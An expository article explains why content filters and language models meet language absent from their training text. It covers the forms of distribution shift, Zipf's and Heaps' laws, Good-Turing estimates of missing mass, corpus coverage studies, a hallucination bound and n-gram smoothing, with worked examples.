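# Distributional Shift in Deployed Language Models: Why Training Text Never Covers Every Use of Words

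## Training text, deployed filters and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it processes in use. In language software, the difference lies in which words people use, how they combine them and what they mean by them. For example, a hate speech classifier flagged the comment "White's attack on Black is brutal", which a viewer had written under a chess video on YouTube. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, ran two such classifiers on 681,995 comments from five chess channels. One was trained on tweets and the other on posts from a white supremacist forum. In both sources, "black" and "white" usually mean something other than the two sides in a chess game.

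The comment illustrates the general claim that content filters must handle word situations absent from their training. A word situation is a word together with its surrounding text, intended sense, speakers, setting and date. A content filter allows a text, blocks it or sends it to a human reviewer. Its developers train it on existing text, and it is then applied to new text that users write.

### How a model learns to predict text

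Many current filters use a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far. The simplest kind calculates these probabilities from counts in its training text, called a corpus. In *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through a small corpus of questions about restaurants in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs there 2,533 times, and "want" follows it 827 times, so the model's probability for "want" after "i" is 827/2,533, or about 0.33. Multiplying such probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence, which is 0.000031 for "i want english food".

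Large language models do the same job with a neural network in place of the table of counts. During training, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. Because the network computes probabilities from learned features instead of looking up counts, it can give a sensible probability to a sequence that never occurred in the corpus. Its parameters are still learned only from the corpus, unless the developers train the model further.

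### From a text to a score and a decision

To turn such a model into a filter, a developer can ask it a question with two possible answers and read off the probabilities. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for moderation models, offers option A (flag the text) and option B (do not flag it). If the model gives these options the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the score of a text $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}.$$

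With $p_A = 0.6$ and $p_B = 0.2$, the score is 0.75. The filter flags the text if its score $s(x)$ is higher than a threshold $t$. Google's ShieldGemma works this way, with the answers "Yes" and "No" and a threshold of 0.5, according to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit of current moderation systems. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation returns a score for each category of harm without showing which scores count as unacceptable, and Meta's LlamaGuard 3 returns only a verdict and a hazard category. Platforms are moving to these systems as Perspective API, a widely used older toxicity scorer, goes out of service.

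Where to put the threshold is a choice between two kinds of error. Suppose a filter scores 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are truly harmful:

| | Filter flags the post | Filter passes the post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 450 (false positives) | 8,550 | 9,000 |

A false negative is a harmful text that the filter passes, and a false positive is a harmless text that it flags. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter catches, here 800/1,000, or 0.80. Lowering the threshold raises recall and produces more false positives.

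False positives can be reported as a percentage of harmless posts or of flagged posts, and the two are easy to confuse. The filter in the table flags 5% of harmless posts (450 of 9,000), but 36% of the posts it flags are harmless (450 of 1,250). The chess study's headline figure is a percentage of flagged comments. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh checked 1,000 of these by hand and found that 82.4% were harmless. The classifier trained on tweets flagged only 1.25% of all the chess comments. In a separate sample of 100 comments it flagged, 87 were false positives, so it wrongly flagged roughly 1.1% of all comments.

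Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, does not show which kind of error a filter makes. A filter that passed every post in the table would be 90% accurate. In Hu's tests, on sets with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, a model of similar size, flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

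### Three forms of shift

Write $y$ for the correct label of a text $x$. Let $P(x, y)$ be the probability that the source of the training data yields text $x$ with label $y$, and $Q(x, y)$ the same probability for the texts that arrive once the filter is in use. Distribution shift means that $P(x, y) \neq Q(x, y)$. Either distribution splits into factors in two ways,

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y),$$

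and the three standard forms of shift differ in which factor moves.

In *covariate shift* the mix of texts changes, so $Q(x) \neq P(x)$, while the correct label for any given text stays the same. New vocabulary is the clearest example. Jurafsky and Martin cite a tweet in African American English whose writer complains that "my phone finna die", where "finna" marks the immediate future. The word may not appear in the training data of a filter trained on newspaper comments, but a competent reader would have called the tweet harmless at any time. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) ranks covariate shift as the easiest form of shift to tackle without further training, because the rule to be learned does not change.

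In *label shift*, the share of each label changes, $Q(y) \neq P(y)$, but the mix of texts within each label does not. If a harassment campaign raises the harmful share of the stream in the table from 10% to 30%, recall stays at 0.80, but the filter misses 600 harmful posts instead of 200. Moving from a research dataset to a real platform usually lowers the harmful share. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, found that 0.16% of posts there were hateful, compared with 31% in English hate speech datasets. With a harmful share of 1%, the filter in the table would catch 80 harmful posts and flag 495 harmless ones, and 86% of its flags would be wrong.

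*Concept shift* changes $P(y \mid x)$, so the same words now need a different label. For example, "gammon" used to mean ham and became a British political insult, so "Look at that gammon", once a remark about food, may now be an insult. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) use the word as an example in *Hatevolution*, their study of changing hate speech. This form of shift is the hardest to notice because the incoming text can look exactly the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online machine-learning textbook, gives the limiting case, in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight but the pictures stay the same. No number of unlabelled pictures could reveal the change. The chapter concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how $P$ and $Q$ are related.

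Which form the chess comment belongs to depends on what one counts as the input. If $x$ includes the fact that the comment stands under a chess video, the comment is simply an unfamiliar text, and the shift is covariate. Most filters receive the words alone. Writing $c$ for the setting,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c \mid x).$$

The right label for words without their context is therefore an average over the settings in which people write them. When a filter moves from political forums to chess channels, the distribution of settings given the words changes from $P(c \mid x)$ to $Q(c \mid x)$, and the average changes too. For a filter that sees only the text, this is concept shift, even though readers would still judge each comment the same way in its setting. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats such hidden variables as a separate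 component of shift, which established remedies fail to address because they account only for what a model can capture from the text.

The hidden variable that changes a word's meaning is often the speaker. Chance and Chang study slurs that members of the insulted group have reclaimed, which can express pride or contempt depending on who writes them. The hidden variable can also be a game, as in World of Tanks chat, where "kill that Tiger" is an instruction about a tank (Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues, 2026, in *thaulab@EEUCA 2026*). Real streams of text mix all of these changes, and Di Bonaventura and colleagues do not try to separate them in their data.

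The filter can itself alter $Q$, because spammers whose messages are blocked write different ones, which the filter must then classify.

### The sampling gap

A filter would meet unfamiliar language even if $Q$ equalled $P$. Any corpus is a finite sample from $P$, so it lacks many sequences that are possible under $P$. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a corpus that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but not "ruby slippers". This shortfall is called the sampling gap. More text from the same source narrows the gap but does not close it, because language has so many rare words (a pattern known as Zipf's law). The sequences missing from the corpus always have some total probability, called the missing mass.

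Shift is a different problem, and more text from the same source does not solve it. Jurafsky and Martin trained one set of simple models on Shakespeare and another on 40 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, then generated sentences from each. Both sets of output resemble English, but the samples share no sentences and almost no phrases. Training the first set on more text like Shakespeare's would not have helped it predict a report on oil prices.

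The extreme case is a word coined after the training text ends. Every text $x$ that contains the word has $P(x) = 0$, so even an infinite corpus from the old source would lack it. The standard correction for covariate shift also fails here. It weights each training example by $Q(x)/P(x)$ so that the old data match the new mix, but where $P(x) = 0$ the weight would have to be infinite, and the corpus has no example to apply it to.

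A filter can still judge unfamiliar text correctly. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the entire web is too small to give reliable counts for whole sentences, because people constantly invent new ones. Most posts of any length are therefore new to the filter that scores them, and models are built to generalize to unseen input. In the chess study, the two classifiers left 98.75% and 99.57% of the comments unflagged, although neither had been trained on a chess corpus. Most of those decisions were presumably right, but Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh checked only flagged comments, so the number of hateful comments the classifiers missed is unknown. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, also reports that large language models have some resilience to mild covariate shift. Familiarity with a word doesn't guarantee a correct judgment, however, since a filter that has seen "gammon"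 a thousand times on menus may be worse at recognizing the insult than one that has never seen the word.

### Why good test scores can miss the problem

Developers usually divide their labelled data into a training set, from which the model learns, a development set, on which they compare versions and choose settings such as the threshold, and a test set, which they keep aside for a final check. If they divide one collection at random, all three parts come from $P$. For a filter $f$, the test then estimates the first of these quantities, while users experience the second:

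$$\text{error on the test} \approx \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,[f(x) \neq y], \qquad \text{error in use} = \sum_{x,y} Q(x,y)\,[f(x) \neq y].$$

The bracket is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. A test on held-out texts reflects the sampling gap, because those texts are new to the model, but it doesn't reflect shift, because $Q$ does not appear in the first sum. Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise that the test set "should reflect the language we want to use the model for," such as chemistry lectures for a system that transcribes them or hotel bookings for one that translates them.

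In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small toxicity classifier on comments from one dataset, Jigsaw, and set its threshold on held-out Jigsaw comments with a target recall of 0.85. Recall was 0.71 on a second dataset, DynaHate. This was a severe test, because people collected DynaHate's examples adversarially to expose classifiers' weaknesses. In a milder test, the researchers trained on earlier comments from one source and tested on later ones, and recall was 0.845, almost exactly the target. The size of the loss depends on the shift, and developers cannot predict it from a score on the original source.

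In a larger comparison, *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in 2022, then ran the public hate speech models of 2024 on them. They scored the models by average precision, which is high when hateful posts rank above the rest. The mean was 87.2% on short test sentences written to probe known difficulties, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of that fall is due to the rarity of hateful posts, because a model that ranked posts at random would score about the share that were hateful, which averaged 0.7% that day. But the models also ranked many posts that were offensive but not hateful near the top, and academic datasets often emphasized different groups from those attacked on Twitter.

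Even a test set that matches its purpose goes out of date. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked 20 language models on four fixed hate speech benchmarks and again on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, scored year by year. The fixed benchmarks agreed moderately with one another (average rank correlation 0.36), but their correlations with the year-by-year ranking were between −0.15 and −0.28. A high rank on the fixed benchmarks was therefore no useful guide to performance on changing language. Twenty models are too few to establish that the best models on fixed tests do worse on changing language, because the margins of error all include zero.

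## Why every corpus leaves words and phrases out

The sampling gap would exist even if nobody coined a word or gave an old one a new meaning, because people use the words they already have so unevenly. Linguists call each distinct word a type and each occurrence of it a token. *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing* (Manning and Schütze, 1999) reports that Mark Twain's *Tom Sawyer* has 71,370 tokens but only 8,018 types, so a type occurs about nine times on average. Few types come near that average. The 100 most common account for 50.9% of the text, while 3,993 types, almost half of the vocabulary, occur exactly once.

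### Zipf's law

If one ranks the types from the commonest down, frequency falls roughly as one over rank. With $f(r)$ for the frequency of the type at rank $r$ and $k$ for a constant,

$$f(r) \approx \frac{k}{r}.$$

This is Zipf's law. It implies that frequency times rank stays about the same all the way down the list, which is easy to check in *Tom Sawyer*:

| Word | Rank | Frequency | Frequency × rank |
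|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 3,332 | 3,332 |
| he | 10 | 877 | 8,770 |
| two | 100 | 104 | 10,400 |
| family | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Applausive | 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 |

The product of rank and frequency stays between 8,000 and about 10,000 over most of the list, but Zipf's law fails at the top, where "the" occurs less than half as often as the law predicts. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot proposed a more flexible formula, $f(r) = P(r + \rho)^{-B}$, in which $\rho$ flattens the top of the curve and $B$ sets how steeply the rest falls. Manning and Schütze get a good fit with $\rho = 100$ and $B = 1.15$ for the Brown corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English. Zipf's original law predicts too many occurrences in that corpus for words beyond rank 10,000.

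In larger corpora, the tail is steeper still. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), a theoretical study, cites analyses in which frequency falls as $1/r$ down to a certain rank and then much faster, with an exponent that varies between corpora but is closer to 2. We can learn little from the law about how people choose words, because a program that types letters and spaces at random also produces "words" that follow Mandelbrot's formula. Under any of these formulas, almost all words are rare, so a language model's training corpus contains few examples of each.

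### Heaps' law

Zipf's law describes one corpus at a fixed length. Heaps' law describes how the number of types, $V$, grows with the number of tokens, $N$:

$$V = cN^{\beta}, \qquad \beta < 1.$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, for example, doubling the corpus multiplies the vocabulary by about 1.74. Under this law, new words appear less often as the corpus grows, but they never stop appearing.

Lü, Zhang and Zhou (2010), in *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law*, derive the second law from the first. Let frequency fall as a power $\alpha$ of rank, so that $f(r) = f(1)\,r^{-\alpha}$. The rarest type stands at rank $V$ and occurs once, which gives $f(1) = V^{\alpha}$. The frequencies of all the types must add up to the length of the corpus, so

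$$N = \sum_{r=1}^{V} V^{\alpha} r^{-\alpha} \approx V^{\alpha}\int_1^V r^{-\alpha}\,dr = \frac{V^{\alpha} - V}{\alpha - 1}.$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than 1 and the corpus is large, $V^{\alpha}$ is much bigger than $V$. Then $N \approx V^{\alpha}/(\alpha - 1)$, and solving for $V$ gives

$$V \approx \big[(\alpha - 1)N\big]^{1/\alpha}.$$

This is Heaps' law with $\beta = 1/\alpha$. When $\alpha = 1$, the integral gives $N = V \ln V$ instead. For the 8,018 types in *Tom Sawyer*, that formula predicts a text of about 72,100 words, and the book has 71,370. The agreement is partly luck, since the same calculation predicts 8,018 occurrences of "the", which is too many.

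The derivation works less well for vocabulary growth within a book. Lü and colleagues point out that the simple relation $\beta = 1/\alpha$ holds only for very large corpora, and that real values of $\alpha$ are often close to 1, where the approximation is poor. At $\alpha = 1$ their formula makes the exponent rise slowly as the text gets longer, but in most books it falls. Fontanelli and Li (2025), in *Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law*, tracked vocabulary growth through 20 books. If Heaps' law were exact, a plot of $\log V$ against $\log N$ would be a straight line. For *War and Peace* the best straight line has a slope of 0.66, but it runs above the data at both ends and below them in the middle. A curve with a quadratic term fits almost perfectly. Its slope, the exponent at that point in the book, falls from about 0.73 after the first 1,000 words to about 0.44 after all 566,051.

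A tail that steepens, as it does in large corpora, would produce this kind of bend, because $\alpha = 2$ gives an exponent of only 0.5. One of the exceptions among the 20 books is Pliny's *Natural History*, an encyclopedic work whose vocabulary jumps partway through. Fontanelli and Li suggest that the changing topics cause the jump.

Harald Baayen's 2001 book on vocabulary statistics, *Word Frequency Distributions*, explains why ordinary corpora are nowhere near running out of new words, even if the slope keeps falling. Sampson's review of the book retells its comparison with throwing a die. After $n$ throws, the expected number of faces that have come up exactly once is $n(5/6)^{n-1}$. This peaks at about 2.4 at five or six throws and then declines. By 40 throws it is about 0.03, and all six faces have almost certainly appeared. Someone testing a die for bias would throw it hundreds of times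 and never think about the first few throws.

Even in the largest samples that Baayen considered, new words kept appearing. The vocabulary was still growing, and so was the number of words seen only once, with no sign of levelling off. Baayen calls this range the zone of a "large number of rare events". In this range, the average number of occurrences per distinct word keeps changing as the sample grows, even at tens of millions of words. Comparing the averages of texts of different lengths can therefore be misleading. A higher average suggests a poorer vocabulary, and *Through the Looking-Glass* averages 10.09 against 10.00 for *Alice in Wonderland*. But *Through the Looking-Glass* is longer, and when it is cut to the length of *Alice*, its average drops to 9.71.

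### Estimating the missing mass

We can estimate the total probability of the words missing from a text by counting the words that occur in it only once. Suppose someone deletes one token at random from *Tom Sawyer* and then searches the rest of the book for the same word. The search fails only if the deleted token was one of the 3,993 words that occur once among the book's 71,370 tokens, so the probability of failure is about 5.6%. If the next word from the same source behaves like a randomly deleted one, it has about the same chance of being new.

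This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. To derive it, let $p_w$ be the probability of word $w$, and suppose that the source draws $N$ tokens independently. A word is absent from all of them with probability $(1-p_w)^N$, so the expected missing mass is

$$E[M_N] = \sum_w p_w (1-p_w)^{N}.$$

A word occurs exactly once with probability $Np_w(1-p_w)^{N-1}$. If $N_1$ is the number of types that occur once, then

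$$\frac{E[N_1]}{N} = \sum_w p_w (1-p_w)^{N-1} = E[M_{N-1}].$$

The right-hand side is the expected missing mass of a corpus one token shorter, and in a long corpus one token makes almost no difference. The missing mass is therefore about

$$\frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{3{,}993}{71{,}370} \approx 5.6\%.$$

About one word in 18 of further text from the same source would not appear in the book. This share is much smaller than the 49.8% of types that occur once, because each of those types contributes only one token.

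The missing mass is also the rate at which new types arrive, since each further token adds a type to the vocabulary only if its word was missing. Under Heaps' law, $V = cN^{\beta}$, this rate is $\beta cN^{\beta-1}$, so halving the missing mass takes $2^{1/(1-\beta)}$ times as much text. For $\beta = 0.5$, which is about the value at the end of *Tom Sawyer* ($N_1/V = 0.498$), that is four times as much. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) gives a rough value of $\beta = 0.8$ for texts the length of a novel, and at that value halving the missing mass takes 32 times as much text.

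The estimate can be very accurate. Manning and Schütze report a test by Kenneth Church and William Gale on 44 million words of Associated Press newswire. Church and Gale counted pairs of adjacent words instead of single words, and split the pairs at random into two halves of 22 million. In the first half, 2,018,046 pairs occurred once, so the Good-Turing estimate predicts that about 2,018,000 pairs in the second half will be absent from the first. The actual number was 2,019,187, or 9.2% of the second half.

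The random split helped because both halves came from the same source and each article's pairs were scattered across both. In ordinary use, the next text is a new article or chapter, and words cluster by topic. In *Alice in Wonderland*, "queen", "turtle" and "hatter" are common in some passages and absent from others. Baayen found that models which treat words as independent draws overestimate how large a vocabulary will be at other text lengths. The error disappeared when he shuffled the book's sentences into random order, so the cause was clustering by topic, not grammar.

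Clustering probably makes the Good-Turing estimate too low for a new chapter. In an extreme case, every chapter of a book would have its own vocabulary and use each word at least twice. No word would occur exactly once, so the estimate would be zero, yet every word in the next chapter would be new.

Distribution shift adds to the missing mass by an amount that can't be estimated from $N_1/N$. The 5.6% applies to more text like *Tom Sawyer*, not to newswire, where a sample of the same length has over 11,000 types. Manning and Schütze cite "ergativity" and "causativize", which may well appear in a corpus that includes linguistics papers but are unlikely to appear in any other, however large.

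### From words to combinations

Most new text contains few new words, but it combines familiar words in new ways. Manning and Schütze collected counts from five of Jane Austen's novels, 617,091 words in total, and applied them to a sixth, *Persuasion*. Text from the same source is close to the ideal case, yet ordinary words such as "decides" and "wart" were missing from the five novels, and combinations were missing far more often. A sentence in *Persuasion* contains the words "she was inferior to both sisters". In the other novels, "was" occurs 9,409 times and is followed by 1,481 different words, but never by "inferior". A model that relied on counts alone would give this sentence a probability of zero, so textbook methods reserve some probability for unseen sequences, a technique called smoothing.

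Combinations go missing because their possible number grows much faster than any corpus. Jurafsky and Martin use the complete works of Shakespeare, which have 884,647 tokens and 29,066 types. If any type could follow any other, the number of possible pairs would be

$$29{,}066^2 \approx 844{,}800{,}000.$$

A text of 884,647 words has only 884,646 places where two words meet. Even if Shakespeare had never used the same pair twice, his works would contain

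$$\frac{884{,}646}{844{,}800{,}000} \approx 0.1\%$$

of the possible pairs. At least 99.8% must be absent, whatever he wrote. For sequences of four words the number of possibilities rises to $7 \times 10^{17}$, and the counts become so thin that a model built from them has little choice except to copy. After "It cannot be", such a model can continue in only six ways, with "but", "I", "that", "thus", "this" or a full stop.

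The 99.8% figure counts every possible pair equally, so "the the" has the same weight as "ruby slippers". It is not an error rate, because most of the absent pairs are sequences that nobody would write. Sampson notes that "the the" would turn up every couple of pages if words were drawn independently, but grammar rules it out almost everywhere. The missing mass measures how often a model will meet an unseen pair by weighting each pair by how often people use it. In the newswire test, the first half of the corpus lacked about 75 billion possible pairs, which together made up only 9.2% of the second half.

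The missing mass tends to grow with the length of the sequence, although the sources and sizes of the corpora below also differ:

| Corpus | Tokens in the corpus | Sequence | Share of further text that is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tom Sawyer* | 71,370 | one word | 5.6% (estimate) |
| Associated Press | 22 million | two words | 9.2% (measured) |
| IBM patent texts | 1.5 million | three words | 23% (measured) |

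Even these percentages are not error rates. A model that has learned how adjectives behave can handle "was inferior" without having seen the pair.

### Corpora the size of the web

The corpora in the table are tiny by current standards, but even web-scale text leaves some phrases out. Manning and Schütze made a similar point in 1999. After giving the patent result, they grant that the corpus was small and that more text would fill some of its holes, but "in practice it is never a general solution to the problem." In their example, the phrase "comes across" occurred ten times in one corpus, followed by "as" eight times and by "more" and "a" once each. A hundred occurrences would probably include "comes across the" and "comes across some", but any number can also follow the phrase, and no corpus will contain every number.

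Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a searchable index of five trillion tokens that can be used to test this. It contains at least two quadrillion distinct sequences of various lengths, but at most five trillion of them can be four words long, which is less than 0.001% of the four-word sequences that Shakespeare's vocabulary allows. Most of those possible sequences are nonsense, so it is more useful to ask how much real text the corpus covers.

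Liu and colleagues measured this on a smaller part of their data, 360 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a collection called the Pile. They took documents held out from the same collection, after removing from the corpus any text that overlapped heavily with them. For each token in these documents, they found the longest run of tokens immediately before it that also occurs in the corpus. The run was at least four tokens long for over 90% of tokens, and the median was six. So at a typical point in a new document, the last seven tokens do not occur as a sequence anywhere in the corpus.

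They then checked whether the corpus could predict the next token. In 47% of cases it gave the actual next token a probability above one half, compared with 29% for a conventional model that looks back only four tokens. For more than half of all tokens, the corpus contained only one continuation of the matching run. The new document continued the same way in 75% of these cases. In the other quarter, the actual next token had never followed that run in the corpus's 360 billion tokens. These mismatches make up about an eighth of the text, and they come from documents of the same kind as the corpus, with no deliberate shift of topic or period.

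*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) puts the boundary in a similar place. It compares stories, poems and solutions to practical puzzles with the Pile and with Dolma, another large open corpus. It counts sequences of four, five and six tokens because almost no shorter sequence was new and almost every longer one was. Sequences become mostly new at a slightly shorter length than in the infini-gram results, perhaps because the Pile's held-out documents include formulaic material such as emails and grant abstracts.

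A large enough corpus covers most short sequences. In the patent texts that Bahl and colleagues studied in 1983, 23% of three-word sequences were absent from the training text, but a modern corpus lacks very few. One that was missing is "dumbed-down escapist fare". Language Log's *The sparseness of linguistic data* quotes a newspaper article which found that this phrase and eight others of three words, all from a single book review, had never appeared in the text indexed by Google. Nearly every sequence longer than six or seven tokens is new to even the largest corpus yet built, and most sentences are longer than that.

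Counts of unseen sequences overstate how much is unfamiliar to a model. An exact search treats a paraphrase as new, although the corpus may contain the same information in other words. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) therefore measures novelty by closeness in meaning to the whole training corpus. A sequence can also be new because it makes no sense. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) uses the infini-gram method to score how unusual a phrase is, while human readers judge separately whether it makes sense, whether it suits its context and whether it seems novel.

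String searches can also understate how much a corpus leaves out, because they cannot show whether a phrase was used with the same sense, speakers and setting. The phrase "attack on Black" could occur thousands of times in news reports without one example from a chess game. Searches are especially likely to miss such gaps for common words, which tend to have more meanings. In Zipf's data, words ranked about 2,000th by frequency had 4.6 meanings on average, compared with 2.1 for words ranked about 10,000th.

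More text keeps improving language models, but at a diminishing rate that Dębowski traces to Zipf's law. In the simplest version of the argument, a text is a series of statements that each name an item and give one yes-or-no fact about it, and the items appear with Zipf-like frequencies. A model can predict the fact only if the item has come up before, so its avoidable error is proportional to the missing mass and falls as $N^{-(1-\beta)}$. With $\beta = 0.8$ the exponent is 0.2, and halving the avoidable error takes 32 times as much text. Real language models have much more to learn than isolated facts, and the theory does not predict their progress accurately. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.095, which would mean that halving the error takes nearly 1,500 times as much text, but other studies' results vary widely.

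### Facts that appear once

The Good-Turing estimate also explains some of the false statements that language models produce. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help you work out the next person's. In their mathematical model, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers, independently of the other questions. The training data consist of $N$ examples, each pairing a question with its correct answer or with "I don't know".

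The singleton rate $s$ is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by $N$. This is the Good-Turing estimate applied to facts. It approximates the probability that the next question is one whose answer the training data never gave. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

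Here $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces answers to which it gives a probability above $1/m$ and how often those answers occur in the training data. The standard training objective tends to keep this difference small.

If $s = 0.2$, $N$ is 100 million and $\delta$ is zero, the two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so the model must give false answers at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.9, which makes the lower bound negative and therefore uninformative. For large $N$ the bound is nearly exact, because the paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate is at most slightly above $s$.

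The unavoidable errors concern facts that the model never saw in training. The facts it saw once only indicate how many unseen facts there are, and the model may remember those it saw once perfectly well. The result applies to base models, which have been trained only to predict text. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated in the sense of $\delta$, and later training can move a model in that direction. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as a separate source of error, since the theorem covers only the case where questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training.

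The result doesn't carry over directly to the meanings of words. It assumes that the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another, which is true of birthdays but not of word meanings. Someone who has never seen "soonish" can work it out from "soon" and "-ish", and a reader who has never seen "dumbed-down escapist fare" understands it at once. The sentence around an unknown word usually narrows down its meaning further.

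The theorem also gives no useful bound for a filter that decides whether to flag or pass a text. There is only one wrong answer, so $m = 1$, the term $2/m$ equals 2, and the lower bound is negative whatever the singleton rate. For two-way choices with one right answer, the paper gives a different bound, which depends on how well the best possible model of a given design could separate right answers from wrong ones, not on the number of facts seen once.

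The closest parallel to a birthday is a code word that people choose arbitrarily and use in sentences that give no hint of its meaning. A filter trained without an explanation of the word could only guess. It would still be right far more often than a model guessing a birthday, because it has two options instead of 365.

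## How textbook methods assign probability to unseen phrases

A model built only from counts gives a probability of zero to any pair of words missing from its corpus. The corpus of restaurant questions contains "food to" 15 times but never "lunch to", so such a model gives "I want lunch to go" a probability of zero. Jurafsky and Martin use the term "zeros" for sequences that are absent from the training text but appear in later text. Zeros are common even among words that go well together. Jurafsky and Martin chose eight such words, and half of the 64 possible pairs never occur in the corpus.

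Giving unseen phrases zero probability makes the model underestimate perfectly good ones such as "ruby slippers". Because the model multiplies the probabilities of successive words, a single zero also makes the probability of the whole text zero, however ordinary the rest of it is.

A zero also breaks perplexity, the standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text. For a text $W$ of $N$ words,

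$$\text{perplexity}(W) = P(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_N)^{-1/N}.$$

In a language with only three words, "red", "green" and "blue", a model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text, equivalent to choosing among three equally likely words at every step. A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue", because it predicts most of that text well. Jurafsky and Martin trained models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on 1.5 million more. Perplexity was 962 for a model that used only the frequencies of single words, 170 for one that used pairs and 109 for one that used sequences of three. If a model had given even one word in the test text a probability of zero, its perplexity would have been undefined, because the formula divides by the probability of the whole text.

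Smoothing avoids giving unseen sequences zero probability by taking some probability from the sequences in the corpus. The Good-Turing method estimates the total probability of the unseen sequences, but a model still has to divide that total among them.

### Adding to every count

The simplest method adds one to the count of every possible pair. If $C(vw)$ is the number of times word $w$ follows word $v$, and $V$ is the number of types in the vocabulary, then

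$$P_{\text{add-one}}(w \mid v) = \frac{C(vw) + 1}{C(v) + V}.$$

The denominator grows by $V$ because each of the $V$ words that could follow $v$ has gained one occurrence. In the restaurant corpus $V$ is 1,446. "Want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times, so the probability of "to" after "want" changes from

$$\frac{608}{927} \approx 0.66 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{608+1}{927+1{,}446} = \frac{609}{2{,}373} \approx 0.26.$$

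This is the probability that the original formula would give if "want to" had occurred only 238 times.

So much probability moves because add-one smoothing in effect adds 1,446 invented occurrences of "want", each followed by a different word, to the 927 real ones in the corpus, for a total of 2,373. The printed counts show that at most 305 different words ever followed "want". The other 1,141 or more each receive a probability of 1/2,373, which adds up to at least 48%. The effect is larger for rarer words. "Chinese" occurs only 158 times, and the probability of "food" after it falls by a factor of ten.

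An obvious repair is to add a smaller number $k$ instead of one:

$$P_{\text{add-}k}(w \mid v) = \frac{C(vw) + k}{C(v) + kV}.$$

With $k = 0.01$, the common pairs keep most of their probability:

| Pair | Count | No smoothing | Add-one | Add-0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| want to | 608 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| chinese food | 82 | 0.52 | 0.052 | 0.48 |
| lunch to | 0 | 0 | 0.00056 | 0.000028 |
| lunch chinese | 0 | 0 | 0.00056 | 0.000028 |

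Developers can choose $k$ by trying several values on a development set, but Jurafsky and Martin report that add-$k$ still works badly for language modelling because it often takes the wrong amount from each count.

Both methods also fail to distinguish likely unseen phrases from unlikely ones. In the last two rows of the table, they give "lunch to" and "lunch chinese" the same probability, although only the first is ordinary English. In their lecture slides *corpora, language models, and smoothing*, Shi and Penn (2026) make the same point about Good-Turing smoothing with the phrases "McGill genius" and "McGill brainbox". If a corpus contains neither phrase, the method gives them equal probability, although "McGill genius" is likelier to appear because "genius" is a much more common word than "brainbox".

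### Falling back on shorter sequences

Interpolation uses this kind of information. It mixes the estimate from a long sequence with estimates from shorter ones, for which the corpus has more evidence. For a word $w$ after the words $u$ and $v$,

$$\hat{P}(w \mid u, v) = \lambda_1 P(w) + \lambda_2 P(w \mid v) + \lambda_3 P(w \mid u, v),$$

where the weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ add up to 1. In a model that uses only pairs and single words, "lunch to" and "lunch chinese" get nothing from the pair counts, so their probabilities depend on how common "to" and "chinese" are. The corpus contains "to" 2,417 times and "chinese" 158 times, which makes "lunch to" about 15 times as probable as "lunch chinese", whatever the weights.

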